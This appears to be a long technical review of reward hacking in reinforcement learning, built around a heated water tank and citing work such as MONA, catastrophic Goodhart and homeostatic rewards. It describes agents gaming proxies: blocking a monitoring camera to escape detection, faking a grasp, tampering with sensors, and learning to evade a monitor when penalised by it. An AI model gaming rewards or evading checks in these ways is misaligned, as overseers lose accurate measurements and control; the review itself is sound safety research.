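In OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), people watched pairs of short video clips and chose the one closer to the goal. The system fitted a reward function to their choices and trained a policy on it. One robot that was supposed to grasp an object instead placed its hand between the camera and the object, so it only appeared to grasp it. The camera worked properly, but the flat image didn't show depth well enough for the judges to notice. The researchers fixed this problem by adding thick white lines to the scene as depth cues.

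Later work made the camera part of the reward mechanism. *MONA* (2025) uses a small grid game called Camera Dropbox, in which an agent is meant to push only one box into a hole. Each box in the hole earns 1 point, each step costs 0.01, and a camera ends the run when it detects a box going in. An agent that plans far enough ahead blocks the camera with a box and then pushes two boxes into the hole.

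*MONA* trains the agent on a very short horizon and has an overseer score each step by how promising it looks, so blocking the camera earns nothing by itself. Using the published data, Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, confirmed a hacking rate of 91.5% under ordinary training and 0% under *MONA*. Heath also replaced the perfect overseer with a learned one. In short pilot runs, the best agent trained this way never hacked, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% with the perfect overseer. Heath attributes the low completion rate to too little learning, so the absence of hacking is weak evidence that the learned overseer was safe.

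*MONA* does not cover single-step hacks. The stirrer hack is one if the policy can change both commands in the same minute, because the combination saves energy in that minute.

### Screening each experience before learning from it

*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) turns the idea of judging changes by current values into a working training method. The method applies to algorithms that store experiences (a state, an action, a reward and the next state) and learn from them repeatedly.

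The method first fits a model of the reward to data that contain no hacking. When a new experience has a reward that differs noticeably from the model's prediction, the method trains two copies of the learner for the same number of steps, one with the new experience and one without. It then simulates both policies and scores them with its current reward model and estimate of future returns. If the copy that learned from the experience scores lower, the method discards the experience and resets the environment.

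Opryshko and colleagues tested this in four grid games and three simulated robot tasks. In Reacher, a robot arm earns reward for bringing its tip close to a target with little effort. They added a hidden button, a small region that gives 50 points once the tip has stayed there for 15 consecutive steps. In HalfCheetah, a two-legged robot earns reward for running forward. To imitate a speed sensor that fails close to the ground, they added a bonus for running fast with the front tip very low. The bonus starts only once the tip is 230 millimetres below the zero height, and it equals one point per millimetre below zero.

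Each method had ten training runs, and performance was measured without the bonuses. The ordinary algorithm consistently found the Reacher button once a target happened to fall inside the hidden region. The new method filtered out those experiences and performed about as well as an "Oracle" trained on the intended reward. In HalfCheetah its average was slightly below the Oracle's, but within the margin of error. A policy that stopped learning after the initial data did much worse in both tasks.

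Screening may have contributed little to these two results. Opryshko and colleagues also tried fitting the reward model once, freezing it, and learning from every experience without screening. This matched the Oracle on average in five of the seven tasks, including Reacher and HalfCheetah. Screening clearly mattered in a grid game where a penalty applied only when a supervisor was present. In that game, nine of ten runs without screening did worse than the worst Oracle run.

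They also prove a guarantee. If the method's estimate of a policy's true return is never off by more than ε, it rejects any experience that would lower the true return by more than 2ε. The error in the estimate is at most

ε = ε_R(1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ) + γⁿε_Q

where ε_R is the largest error in the reward model, ε_Q is the largest error in the estimated future return, and n is the number of simulated steps. With γ = 0.95 and n = 30, a reward model that is wrong by up to 0.1 a step gives an ε of about 1.6, even if ε_Q is zero. The guarantee then covers only hacks that cost more than about 3 points of true return.

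The need for hack-free initial data is a serious limitation for a plant. All but one of the experiments also used the simulator's true dynamics to compare the two policies, and a real plant can't be reset after every suspicious reading. Training took 1.8 times as long in Reacher and 4.2 times as long in HalfCheetah.

The method can also miss a stopped stirrer. A reward model fitted to readings and heater commands predicts a good reward for a reading of 60 °C and a command of 18. When the stirrer stops and the tank produces those values, the reward matches the prediction, so the method accepts the experience without checking it. Opryshko and colleagues found a similar weakness in a game where stepping on a bucket made every tomato plant look watered. The method prevented hacking there only when they gave it a model of the world that tracked which plants were actually watered.

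### Defences for the tank

Computing the reward from the simulator's true state removes the incentive to manipulate the thermometer reading, but the policy still acts on readings, so the simulator has to reproduce the thermometer's error. If it does and the policy receives its previous commands as input, the policy can learn to subtract 0.6u from the reading and hold the water at 60 °C. The thermometer then reads 84 °C, so a cut-out that trips at a reading of 80 °C would shut the tank down. If the simulator assumes a perfect thermometer, the policy may learn to bring the reading to 60 °C and leave the water at 45 °C, as PID does.

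A second thermometer helps mainly because a difference between the two readings reveals an error. Suppose the second one sits far from the element and reads the water temperature correctly. If the controller uses the average of the two readings, the water reaches only 51 °C, still 9 degrees too cold, but the readings differ by 18 degrees, which is easy to detect. With three thermometers, the middle reading is correct if two are accurate, but if all three sit near the element, they give the same wrong value. Amodei and colleagues made the same point about combining several rewards, since some bad behaviors can exploit all of them at once.

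Everitt and colleagues point out that an agent has some reason to keep a sensor accurate if it needs that sensor for control, but loses that reason if only the reward uses it. A sensor used only for the reward is therefore safest where the policy's commands can't affect it.

Some plants already have sensors whose readings can be compared. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes several chillers feeding one common pipe. When only one chiller runs, its outlet temperature should equal the pipe's, and plotting the two readings against each other revealed sensors that had drifted. Small differences can remain even after calibration because the sensors sit in slightly different places, so an alarm on the difference needs some tolerance.

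Physical laws provide another check. In a 20 °C room, a steady command of 25 can only hold the tank's water at 45 °C, so a steady reading of 60 °C must be wrong. This check requires knowing the room temperature, since the same reading would be plausible in a 35 °C room. Turning the heater off for one minute avoids most of that problem. Water at 60 °C would cool to 56 °C, but with the thermometer near the element and the stirrer on, the reading would drop from 60 to 42.5 °C because the element no longer warms the thermometer.

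Engineers should keep such checks out of the training reward. *MONA* warns that training against a monitor can teach an agent to avoid detection instead of avoiding the behavior. A tank policy penalized for failing the heater-off test could learn to restart the stirrer and warm the water shortly before each test.

The simplest defence is to restrict the policy's access. If a fixed rule keeps the stirrer running, the policy can't exploit the stirrer. The heating controller in *Generalizing HVAC Control With Domain Randomized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) can only adjust a thermostat's setpoint within a comfortable range, and an existing PID loop runs the equipment. Everitt and colleagues don't expect isolation to hold indefinitely against more capable agents, but a policy that can only output a few numbers has few ways to bypass it.

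Fixing the network's weights before operation prevents further training from finding new ways to exploit the sensor, but it keeps any the network has already learned and does nothing about a thermometer that drifts later. A policy with memory, like that heating controller, can also still change its behavior in response to recent observations, including false readings.

### When learning continues on the plant

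If the policy keeps learning, tampering becomes possible again, because the reward then comes from instruments that the policy's commands can affect. The policy may take a long time to find a way to tamper, though. The cooling controller, for example, had no good simulator and learned from the real plant, which supplied only about 300 samples a day.

Learning on the plant can also compensate for bad sensors, as when the cooling controller learned by itself to correct for some miscalibration. But repairing a sensor then changes the data abruptly. If someone moved the tank's thermometer away from the element, the earlier records would still indicate that a command of 25 holds the water at 60 °C. A learner that kept using those records would underheat the tank until it had enough new data.

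A faulty measurement can also distort what the algorithm learns about the plant. In *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, a 2025 field test in a house, two controllers sent hourly setpoints to a heat pump's thermostat and measured the indoor temperature in the return air duct. Both relied on the thermostat to track its setpoint accurately. One kept a fixed model of the house, while the other updated its model every midnight to match the measured temperatures. If a thermostat in such a system read too warm, it would stop heating early. The fixed model would keep making the same prediction error, but the nightly update could compensate for the missing heat by making the model underestimate the house's insulation.

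## Why might a bounded target resist gaming better than an open-ended one?

A badly placed thermometer can leave the tank 15 degrees too cold even when the controller has a single setpoint, so a bounded target doesn't rule out gaming. There is still a serious argument that it makes gaming rarer and less harmful than an open-ended objective would. The argument has four premises:

1. Going past the target gains nothing.
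2. Extreme states score badly.
3. The measured quantity is close to what the designer wants.
4. Someone can check whether the controller has succeeded.

All four look plausible for a tank with a setpoint of 60 °C, and each can fail.

### Holding steady or always seeking more

The contrast between bounded and open-ended targets goes back at least to 1982, when Harry Klopf compared homeostasis and heterostasis as theories of intelligence. Homeostasis means keeping some quantity near a desired operating point, as the body does with its temperature, while heterostasis means maximising an open-ended objective. According to Lu, Van Roy and colleagues (2021) in *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit*, Klopf thought that heterostasis could explain intelligence and that homeostasis was too limiting to do so. The safety argument is for homeostasis instead, because a controller for a water tank has no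 need to pursue the unknown.

Lu and colleagues point out that changing a sign turns minimisation into maximisation. For example, an algorithm maximises the reward −|T − 60| just as it would maximise T, but with −|T − 60| the designer knows in advance the best score and the temperature that produces it.

Some AI safety researchers now defend bounded goals by analogy with living organisms. An organism has several needs at once, and too much water or warmth harms it just as too little does. The researchers propose giving an artificial agent many targets and penalising the squared distance from each. The agent then gains little by perfecting one quantity while the others drift, and it can stop acting once all of them are in range.

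An example with two tanks sharing a boiler shows how much of this comes from the target and how much from the squaring. Each tank needs 40 units of heat to stay at 60 °C, but the boiler supplies only 60 units. The designer cares slightly more about the first tank, so gives it a weight of 1.1 and the second a weight of 1.

| Objective | First tank | Second tank |
|---|---|---|
| Highest weighted sum of temperatures | 80 °C | 20 °C |
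| Lowest weighted sum of absolute errors | 60 °C | 40 °C |
| Lowest weighted sum of squared errors | 50.5 °C | 49.5 °C |

Under the open-ended objective, the controller sends all the heat to the first tank. With a bounded target, it heats the first tank only to 60 °C and sends the rest to the second. Squaring the errors penalizes large ones disproportionately more than small ones, so the controller then splits the shortage almost equally between the tanks.

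Supporters of this approach accept that it relies on sensible targets. If someone enters the second tank's setpoint as 160 °C instead of 60 °C, the squared-error rule sends that tank all 60 units. It heats to its safe limit of 80 °C while the first goes cold.

### A cap on the reward does little by itself

The argument requires a bounded target, and a bounded reward is not a substitute. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number multiplies every policy's return by that number, so the best policy stays the best. Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the best policy either, provided all runs last equally long. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), a theoretical paper on flawed simulators, uses this fact to rescale any reward with a lowest and highest value to between 0 and 1. The rescaling multiplies all the gaps between policies' returns by the same factor.

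Most physical objectives have a highest value anyway. Suppose a pump can move at most 50 litres a minute, and its controller earns a point per litre. The reward can't exceed 50. Dividing it by 50 caps it at 1, and the best policy still runs the pump at full flow. The tank's temperature has a ceiling too, since the heater can't take the water past 120 °C:

| Reward each minute | Range, for water from 20 to 120 °C | Best temperature |
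|---|---|---|
| T | 20 to 120 | 120 °C |
| (T − 20)/100 | 0 to 1 | 120 °C |
| −\|T − 60\| | −60 to 0 | 60 °C |
| 1 − \|T − 60\|/60 | 0 to 1 | 60 °C |

The second and fourth rewards have the same cap but lead to very different results in the plant, so the position of the peak, rather than the cap, protects the tank.

Capping the reward also does not limit physical damage. Under the last reward in the table, with γ = 0.99, a policy that holds 60 °C forever earns 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 points, so it can never lose more than 100. Suppose a riskier way of warming the tank gains half a point but has a 1-in-1,000 chance of bursting it, after which every reward is 0. The expected loss is at most 0.1 points, so the best policy takes the risk. If the owner would rate a burst tank as a loss of 10,000 points, the expected loss to the owner is 10 points. To express that under the same cap, the designer would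 have to fit all ordinary performance into the top hundredth of the scale, where differences between policies are hard to learn from.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) makes a similar point about share trading. A trading agent whose rewards are clipped to a fixed range has no incentive to account for huge gains or losses.

### How much a hack can gain

If no policy can score more than 1 point a minute, a hack can gain at most the difference between 1 and what an honest policy already earns per minute. For a tank that is at 60 °C and able to stay there, this difference is zero. From a cold start, the best honest policy earns about 98.9 points out of 100, losing the rest while the water warms up, so no hack can gain more than about 1.1 points.

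An open-ended objective has no such limit on the score from a false reading. If the reward is the thermometer reading itself, a controller that tricks the thermometer into showing 500 °C earns 380 points a minute more than it would from the hottest water the heater can produce. Under the setpoint reward, the same false reading scores very poorly. A bounded target therefore gives the controller no reason to exploit most sensor faults, including any that send the reading to the top of its scale. The controller can still gain from faults that produce a reading near 60 °C.

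This advantage depends on the plant being able to reach its target, as the example of the worn heater and the stirrer showed. If the water can't get above 50 °C, hotter water always scores better, so the setpoint reward acts as an open-ended objective. A hack that hides the shortfall can then gain about 17 of the 100 points. The same happens when an operator sets a production target above what the plant can make.

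With a bounded target, extreme states score badly only if the reward includes the quantity that is extreme and still has a slope at that value. Tracey and colleagues' saturating reward flattens out far from the setpoint. A separate problem is that an agent might keep acting after it reaches the target, to become more certain of staying there.

### When a small measurement error stays small

The most favourable mathematical result concerns the third premise. Suppose the proxy reward and the true reward never differ by more than ε in any state. Over a whole run, the two returns of any single policy then differ by at most

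ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε/(1 − γ)

Let P be the policy with the best proxy return and B the policy with the best true return. Then

- true return of P ≥ proxy return of P − ε/(1 − γ)
- proxy return of P ≥ proxy return of B, because P is the best policy for the proxy
- proxy return of B ≥ true return of B − ε/(1 − γ)

Together, these steps show that optimising the proxy loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ) in true return. The factor of 2 arises because the proxy may score B too low and P too high. *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards* (2021) proves both steps and adds a term for imperfect training, which increases the possible loss by the amount the trained policy falls short of the best proxy return.

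For the tank, a thermometer accurate to 0.6 °C gives ε = 0.01 on the scale from 0 to 1. With γ = 0.99, the loss is at most 2 points out of a possible 100, equivalent to an average error of 1.2 °C, which most tank owners would accept.

Under the proof, an open-ended reward gets the same guarantee as a bounded target if its errors are equally small, but a bounded target makes small errors easier to achieve. The proof only uses the errors in states that P and B visit. A controller with a setpoint should spend nearly all its time around 60 °C, where engineers can calibrate the thermometer carefully. A controller that seeks the highest temperature goes to the edge of the plant's range, where instruments have usually been tested less.

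But nobody knows before training which states P will visit, and an optimiser will find a state where the proxy is far too high if it can. Suppose the thermometer is accurate to 0.6 °C, except that a wiring fault makes it show 60 °C when the water is at exactly 20 °C. From a cold start, a policy that never turns the heater on gets a proxy return of 100, more than the honest policy's 98.9. Its true return is 33, a loss of about 66 points. The formula allows this, because ε is now 0.67 and the limit on the loss is 133 points, more than the total at stake.

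In this case the bounded target limited the hack's possible gain to 1.1 points, but the policy still used it. If the tank had started at 60 °C, the policy would have lost points while the water cooled to 20 °C, so the best policy would have kept the water at 60 °C.

In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) considered assuming that the observed reward differs from the true reward by at most a small ε, but rejected this because all their examples violated it. In one, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reward. The true reward there is low, so ε is close to the whole range of the reward. All rewards in the paper lie between 0 and 1, but this cap doesn't help. A setpoint wouldn't help this robot either, because the fault replaces the reward itself instead of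 the measurement used to calculate it.

### Why nearly every proxy is hackable in principle

Hacking can also occur without any sensor fault. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call two rewards *hackable* if there are two policies that they rank in opposite orders. Improving a policy according to one reward can then make it worse according to the other. They prove that if the policies considered include all stochastic policies, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically, as a reward and its rescaled copy do, or if one of them gives every policy the same return.

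A return is a linear sum over all state-action pairs of each pair's reward multiplied by the discounted number of times the policy visits it. A policy that can randomise freely can shift small amounts of its time between pairs in almost any proportion. If two reward functions differ in the relative rewards they give to these pairs, some shift therefore raises the return under one and lowers it under the other.

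Two bounded rewards for the tank, which both reach their maximum of 1 at 60 °C, show this. Suppose the true reward is the Gaussian exp(−(E/2)²) and the proxy is the tolerance band of ±1 °C. One policy holds the water at 61 °C, and another spends half its time at 60 °C and half at 61.1 °C.

| Policy | Proxy, average per minute | True reward, average per minute |
|---|---|---|
| Always 61 °C | 1 | 0.78 |
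| Half at 60 °C, half at 61.1 °C | 0.5 | 0.87 |

The two rewards rank the policies in opposite orders, so they are hackable. Skalse and colleagues use a similar pair, a Gaussian and a step function, to show that a proxy can look like a harmless simplification and still be hackable. Here the reversal lowers the score by only 0.09 points a minute. Their definition counts any reversal, however small, and they call it "arguably too strict" and say that a hackable pair is far from certain to lead to hacking in practice.

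The result changes if the tank's policies can only hold one constant temperature. The band and the Gaussian then never rank two policies in opposite orders, because an error outside the band always has a lower Gaussian score than an error inside it. At worst, the band treats two temperatures as equal when the Gaussian doesn't. More generally, Skalse and colleagues prove that for any finite set of policies that differ in what they visit, every reward forms an unhackable pair with at least one other reward that is neither trivial nor equivalent to it. The proof gradually changes one reward until two policies tie, just before their ranking would reverse, and ties don't count as hacking. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds a missing condition, that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line.

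The impossibility still holds for the set of all policies that score nearly as well as possible and for the set of all almost deterministic policies, because both sets leave room for small changes in every direction. An engineer choosing among ten frozen networks, however, has a finite set. For that set, the theorem guarantees only that some unhackable proxy exists, and that proxy may not be the reward the engineer used.

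Skalse and colleagues also considered whether a reward for a narrow task could leave out the designer's wider concerns. In their example, a robot can clean three equally valuable rooms. Rewarding it for two of them is unhackable, because ignoring the third never reverses the ranking of two outcomes. If only the attic is rewarded, the reward is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms. A reward can therefore safely leave things out only if together they matter no more than any single thing it keeps. A reward for holding a boiler at a temperature setpoint leaves out energy, wear and everything else about the boiler, and for many plants these together matter more than half a degree of accuracy.

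A looser definition suits plants better. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates one from Laidlaw and colleagues, in which a proxy is hackable only if it correlates with the true reward under a reference policy and the policy that maximizes the proxy does worse on the true reward than the reference policy. The natural reference for a plant is the controller already in place. A policy that drifts to 61 °C under the band reward is then a hack if the old PID controller held the tank at exactly 60 °C, but an improvement if the old controller left an offset of 2 degrees.

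A simulator can reverse rankings just as a proxy reward can. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves the corresponding impossibility for simulators and calculates how large the reversals can get. If rewards range from 0 to 1, γ = 0.99, and the simulator's next-state probabilities are off by at most 1 percentage point, the paper's formula allows one policy to score almost 50 points out of 100 higher than another in the simulator and almost 50 points lower on the plant. A reward error of 0.01 loses at most 2 points. The simulator's limit is larger because a wrong next state affects all the rewards after it, so the limit grows roughly with the square of the horizon 1/(1 − γ). The simulator's probabilities must be accurate to about 0.02 percentage points to bring its limit down to 2 points.

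### Rare but enormous errors

Kwa and colleagues study what strong optimisation of a proxy does to the true value when the proxy's errors are occasionally huge. They model the proxy as the true value plus an error. The effect depends on the error's *tail*, meaning how quickly the probability of an error falls as its size grows. In a heavy-tailed distribution, this probability falls more slowly than any exponential, so extreme errors are rare but not negligible.

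Kwa and colleagues had language models in mind, which developers train on a learned proxy reward with a penalty for behaving differently from the original model. The penalty is usually the KL divergence, which measures how much the probabilities of different actions have changed. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, some policies obtain an arbitrarily high proxy reward with almost no penalty and no gain in true value. Such a policy behaves normally nearly all the time and very occasionally does something whose proxy reward is far too high. They call this *catastrophic Goodhart*, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises the true value without limit.

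A plant controller might earn a point for each kilowatt-hour its meter shows as saved. If it can trigger a glitch that shows a million kilowatt-hours saved once in every 10,000 steps, it averages an extra 100 points a step while running the plant normally otherwise. With a setpoint reward, a glitch to a million degrees scores a million points below the best, so the controller gains nothing by triggering it. It may instead avoid good conditions in which the sensor tends to glitch.

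Kwa and colleagues write that a bounded or light-tailed reward prevents catastrophic Goodhart. The benefit of a numerical cap is narrow, though. It limits the reward from a single glitch, but it doesn't stop a policy from collecting a modest false reward every minute, as the policy with the cold tank did. The cap also has to apply to each reward separately. If the designer caps the average reward instead, the glitches still count in full towards the average. Once that average nearly reaches the cap, the policy does best by reducing the penalty, and its true value falls back to that of the original model.

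The favourable result depends heavily on the assumption that the proxy's errors are independent of true value. Suppose the proxy measures very good and very bad policies perfectly but is noisy for mediocre ones. If the noise is wide enough, nearly all the highest scores belong to mediocre policies with lucky errors, even though the errors are light-tailed and average zero. Raising the score further selects luckier errors instead of better policies. Kwa and colleagues tested two open-source reward models in 2024 and found that the scores mostly looked light-tailed. They suspected that optimising such models still makes the results worse because the errors are not independent of true value.

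*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the assumption that the goal and the error are independent, and finds that both the connection between them and the weight of the tail matter. In one of its examples, large errors tend to occur where the true goal has a low value, and maximising the proxy ends up maximising the error.

*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) shows that the method of optimisation also matters. It analyses *best-of-n* selection, which draws n candidates and keeps the one with the highest score. For a broad family of distributions, including some heavy-tailed ones, the score can grow only as a power of log n. Going from 10 candidates to 1,000 triples the limit on the score with exponential tails, and raises it ninefold with a heavier tail in the same family. The paper concludes that best-of-n selection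 avoids the severe form of catastrophic Goodhart for this family. An engineer who trains a few dozen policies and installs the best one is using best-of-n selection, but training each policy is a much stronger search.

Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue from the tail results in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that nobody can work out in advance how much optimisation a flawed objective will stand before the outcome gets worse. They conclude that developers of general-purpose AI need a limit on optimisation itself. Their reasoning assumes that nobody has a mathematical description of the gap between the objective and the intention. Engineers can often get one for a single temperature by calibrating the thermometer, at least for the conditions they test. They are less likely to have one for the tank's energy use, wear and effects on its neighbours taken together.

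### What it takes to check success

Everitt and colleagues prove that checking a reward is impossible without some outside knowledge. Suppose any reward could be the true one and the sensor could corrupt it in any way. Then for every possible plant there is another with the good and bad states swapped, where a different corruption produces identical observations. The true rewards in the two plants always have the same total, so whatever a policy gains in one it loses in the other. The worst-case loss of even the best policy is therefore at least half that of the worst policy.

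"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" gets positive results only by assuming that some states are known to be free of corruption and that the number of corrupt states is limited. A setpoint makes the first assumption easy to satisfy where it matters most. If a controller has to hold water at 60 °C, an engineer only has to check its thermometer against a second one at that temperature. If the controller seeks the hottest water instead, the engineer would have to check the thermometer at whatever temperature the water reaches.

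A bounded target also makes hacking easier to detect, because the designer knows the best possible score. No policy can heat cold water to 60 °C instantly, so a perfect return on a setpoint reward from a cold start reveals a fault before anyone inspects the tank. A surprisingly high score on an open-ended objective could come from a hack or from a better way of running the plant, and someone has to investigate to find out which.

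## What do experiments on bounded rewards show?

The argument for a bounded target is mostly about the policy with the highest return. Training may produce a different policy, so the argument also needs experiments. The most relevant ones use games and simulators, and several use rewards based on biology.

### Homeostatic reinforcement learning

Animals keep quantities such as body temperature and blood sodium close to fixed values. Homeostatic reinforcement learning, which Keramati and Gutkin introduced in 2011, turns this into a reward. The agent has one or more internal quantities, each with a setpoint. A *drive* function measures how far they are from their setpoints, and each step earns the amount by which the drive falls:

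reward = drive before − drive after

A hungry animal therefore gains reward by eating, while an overfed one loses reward. If the tank's drive is its tracking error E, the controller gains 10 points for warming the water from 20 to 30 °C and loses 5 points for overshooting from 60 to 65 °C.

Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025), in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, restate the theory's main result, that maximising this reward is equivalent to minimising the total discounted deviation from the setpoints. Rearranging the return shows why:

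(E₀ − E₁) + γ(E₁ − E₂) + γ²(E₂ − E₃) + … = E₀ − (1 − γ)(E₁ + γE₂ + γ²E₃ + …)

The starting error E₀ is the same for every policy, and the last bracket is the total discounted error. With γ = 0.9, the two cold-start policies that returned −189 and −63 under the reward −|T − 60| now return about 21 and 34, so they keep their ranking. The result depends on discounting, because with γ = 1 the sum telescopes to the first error minus the last. A policy that took a week to reach 60 °C would then score as well as one that took five minutes.

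The original theory assumed that the internal quantities stay constant unless the agent acts, so an agent could reach its setpoint once and then stop. But a tank that loses heat cools even when the agent does nothing. *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents* (Laurencon, Ségerie and colleagues, 2021) extended the theory to continuous time and to quantities that drift by themselves, and showed that the equivalence still holds.

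Minimising total error can mean accepting a larger error for a while. Yoshida and colleagues describe a simulated animal that learned to shiver when a bell signalled coming cold, raising its temperature in advance. A tank controller could likewise overheat the water before an expected cold inflow. That may be sensible, but a reward of this kind doesn't by itself keep the water below 80 °C.

### A capped reward that agents could collect without doing the task

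The rearranged return also shows that a homeostatic reward is capped. From a cold start, no policy can earn more than 40 points for the tank, because the drive can't fall below zero. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) tested whether such a cap prevents a standard learning algorithm from exploiting the reward.

The agents played two small grid games. In DoorKey, an agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. In KeyCorridor, it has to pick up a key, unlock a door and pick up a ball within 270 steps. Finishing earns up to 1 point, and slower finishes earn less. A 17-step solution to DoorKey, which is about as short as a typical layout allows, earns 0.98.

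An untrained agent rarely completes a task by chance, so designers often add smaller rewards along the way. Metoyer added a homeostatic reward based on the needs to explore, grasp an object and open a door. Each need is a number from 0 to 1. It starts at 0.5, grows a little every step, and falls when the agent satisfies it by seeing a new view, picking something up or opening a door. The drive is the sum of the squared needs, which starts at 3 × 0.5² = 0.75. The homeostatic reward can therefore never add more than 0.75 points in an episode, however often the agent satisfies the needs.

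In some runs the agent could also tamper with its reward by using an action that set all three needs to zero. The table shows in how many of 20 training runs the agent learned to finish the game reliably. "Normalisation" is a common option that rescales the learning signal within each small batch of experience.

| Game | Growth of needs per step | Normalisation | With reset action | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
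| DoorKey | 1/160 | on | 1 | 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/160 | off | 0 | 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/40 | on | 1 | 11 |
| DoorKey | 1/40 | off | 0 | 20 |
| KeyCorridor | 1/160 | on | 0 | 20 |

In total, agents with the reset action solved DoorKey in 2 of 80 runs, against 71 of 80 without it.

Agents could have earned a higher return by finishing the task than by giving up on it. An agent that never finishes earns nothing for the task and at most 0.75 from its needs. After the experiments, Metoyer worked out solutions for 200 layouts of each game. On every layout, an agent that pressed reset once or twice and also finished the task would have earned a discounted return of at least 1.46. The trained DoorKey agents earned about 0.7 on the same layouts, which was close to the 0.75 cap but less than half of the available return.

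These calculations assume that the agent can see the entire grid, but the real agents saw only a 7×7 area. The restricted view can't be the main cause of the failure, though, because agents with the same view but no reset action usually succeeded.

By the end of training, the agents' choices were close to random, and they were not pressing the reset button obsessively. They pressed it on 6% to 27% of steps, compared with 14% for a purely random agent. Agents in one setting had typically pressed it on 71% of steps early in training, but this did not last. The trained agents picked up the key in most episodes (73–92%, depending on the setting) but opened the door in only 14–17%.

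Metoyer suggests an explanation but did not test it. A random agent presses reset about 91 times in a full DoorKey episode, which keeps its needs low and probably earns most of the 0.75. It can gain much more only by reaching the goal, which it does so rarely that the frequent small rewards from pressing reset may keep it from learning to do so. The training logs are consistent with this explanation. All but one of the 80 DoorKey agents reached the goal, typically within the first 27,000 of 2 million steps. Of the 77 that reached it and later failed, only 7 had partly learned to reach it before their success declined.

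A cap on the reward limits how much a hack can gain. That argument holds here because the optimal policy still does the task. However, Metoyer writes that the cap "does not prevent a learner from abandoning the task".

### Charging for the exploit

Metoyer then charged the agents for each press, using DoorKey with slowly growing needs and normalisation on.

| Price per press | Runs that solved the game | Typical share of steps spent pressing |
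|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 6.1% |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 4.3% |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0% |

In a simplified version of the game, the optimal policy never presses reset if the penalty for pressing exceeds about 0.011. At a penalty of 0.01, it presses once, at the start. The agents trained at 0.01 instead kept pressing throughout their long episodes, and mostly failed. The agents trained at 0.1 all succeeded, though they learned more slowly than agents with no reset action. Metoyer tested no penalty between 0.01 and 0.1, so the point at which the trained agents' behavior changes is uncertain.

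A designer can only penalize an exploit that somebody has noticed, and an engineer who notices one on a plant can often remove the command it relies on. A penalty is more useful for commands that the controller sometimes needs. For example, a tank's controller might have to recalibrate its thermometer now and then, and a small penalty would discourage it from doing so every minute.

With normalisation on, the reset action also made agents with the extra reward do worse than agents with the task reward alone. Of 20 agents, 11 solved DoorKey with the task reward alone. Adding the needs raised this to 20, but adding the reset action as well reduced it to 1. With normalisation off, no agents succeeded with the task reward alone, so Metoyer could not make the same comparison.

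### Loops that didn't pay

Some agents without the reset action found another way to relieve their need to grasp, by repeatedly dropping the key and picking it up again. With normalisation on, no DoorKey agent settled into this loop when the needs grew by 1/160 per step, but 9 of 20 did at 1/40 and 18 of 20 at 1/30. The loop lost points because the other two needs rose close to their maximum. At a still faster growth rate, agents had negative returns from their needs, between −1.54 and −1.27 per episode.

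Metoyer had predicted that KeyCorridor agents would do the same in 12 of 20 runs at the fastest growth rate. The agents repeated pick-ups early in training, but none was still looping at the end.

This was one of several failed predictions. Metoyer wrote down predictions before each round and grouped them into 23 hypotheses, of which 9 were not supported. A formula for how tempting the loop was did not predict how often agents looped. Another hypothesis was that agents fall into the loop before they discover the goal, but starting them in the goal's room early in training left 10 of 20 looping, compared with 9 without this help. Agents did not learn faster with needs that refill than with needs that stay satisfied. Metoyer had also expected 3 of 20 agents to solve the game with a penalty of 0.1 per press, but all 20 did.

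Publishing these failures makes the main result more believable, since it shows that the predictions could fail. But Metoyer is the preprint's only author and also recorded when the predictions were fixed. The preprint covers two grid games and one learning algorithm, PPO (proximal policy optimisation), with nearly all settings held constant. One of those constant settings controls how strongly training encourages random choices. The failing agents ended up almost random, so a different value might well change the result.

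The games also differ from most plant control because their capped reward was an aid alongside a separate task. For a tank controller trained only on its setpoint, tracking the setpoint is the task. If that controller could make its own thermometer read 60 °C, the policy with the highest return would leave the water cold. Metoyer's result applies most directly to plants where a designer supplements a rarer reward for completion with bonuses for progress, as in the tank that heats water in batches.

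### Traffic, epidemics and blood glucose

In 2022, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt trained agents in simulators of larger systems, using other kinds of flawed proxy reward. They varied the agents' capability by changing the network size, the fineness of the actions, the noise in the observations and the length of training. More capable agents often earned a higher proxy reward and a lower true reward. In some cases the true reward dropped sharply once capability passed a threshold, so tests on a weaker agent may not reveal the problem.

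Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) reused three of the same simulators in *Correlated Proxies*. In the traffic simulator, a policy drives a few autonomous cars among human drivers. The true reward is the negative of total commuting time, and the proxy is average speed. The trained cars blocked the on-ramps, which let highway traffic move freely but left everyone else waiting. In the epidemic simulator, a policy sets lockdown levels, and the proxy omits the political cost. In the glucose simulator, a policy gives insulin to patients with type 1 diabetes. The true reward is the patients' health, and the proxy prioritizes saving money on insulin.

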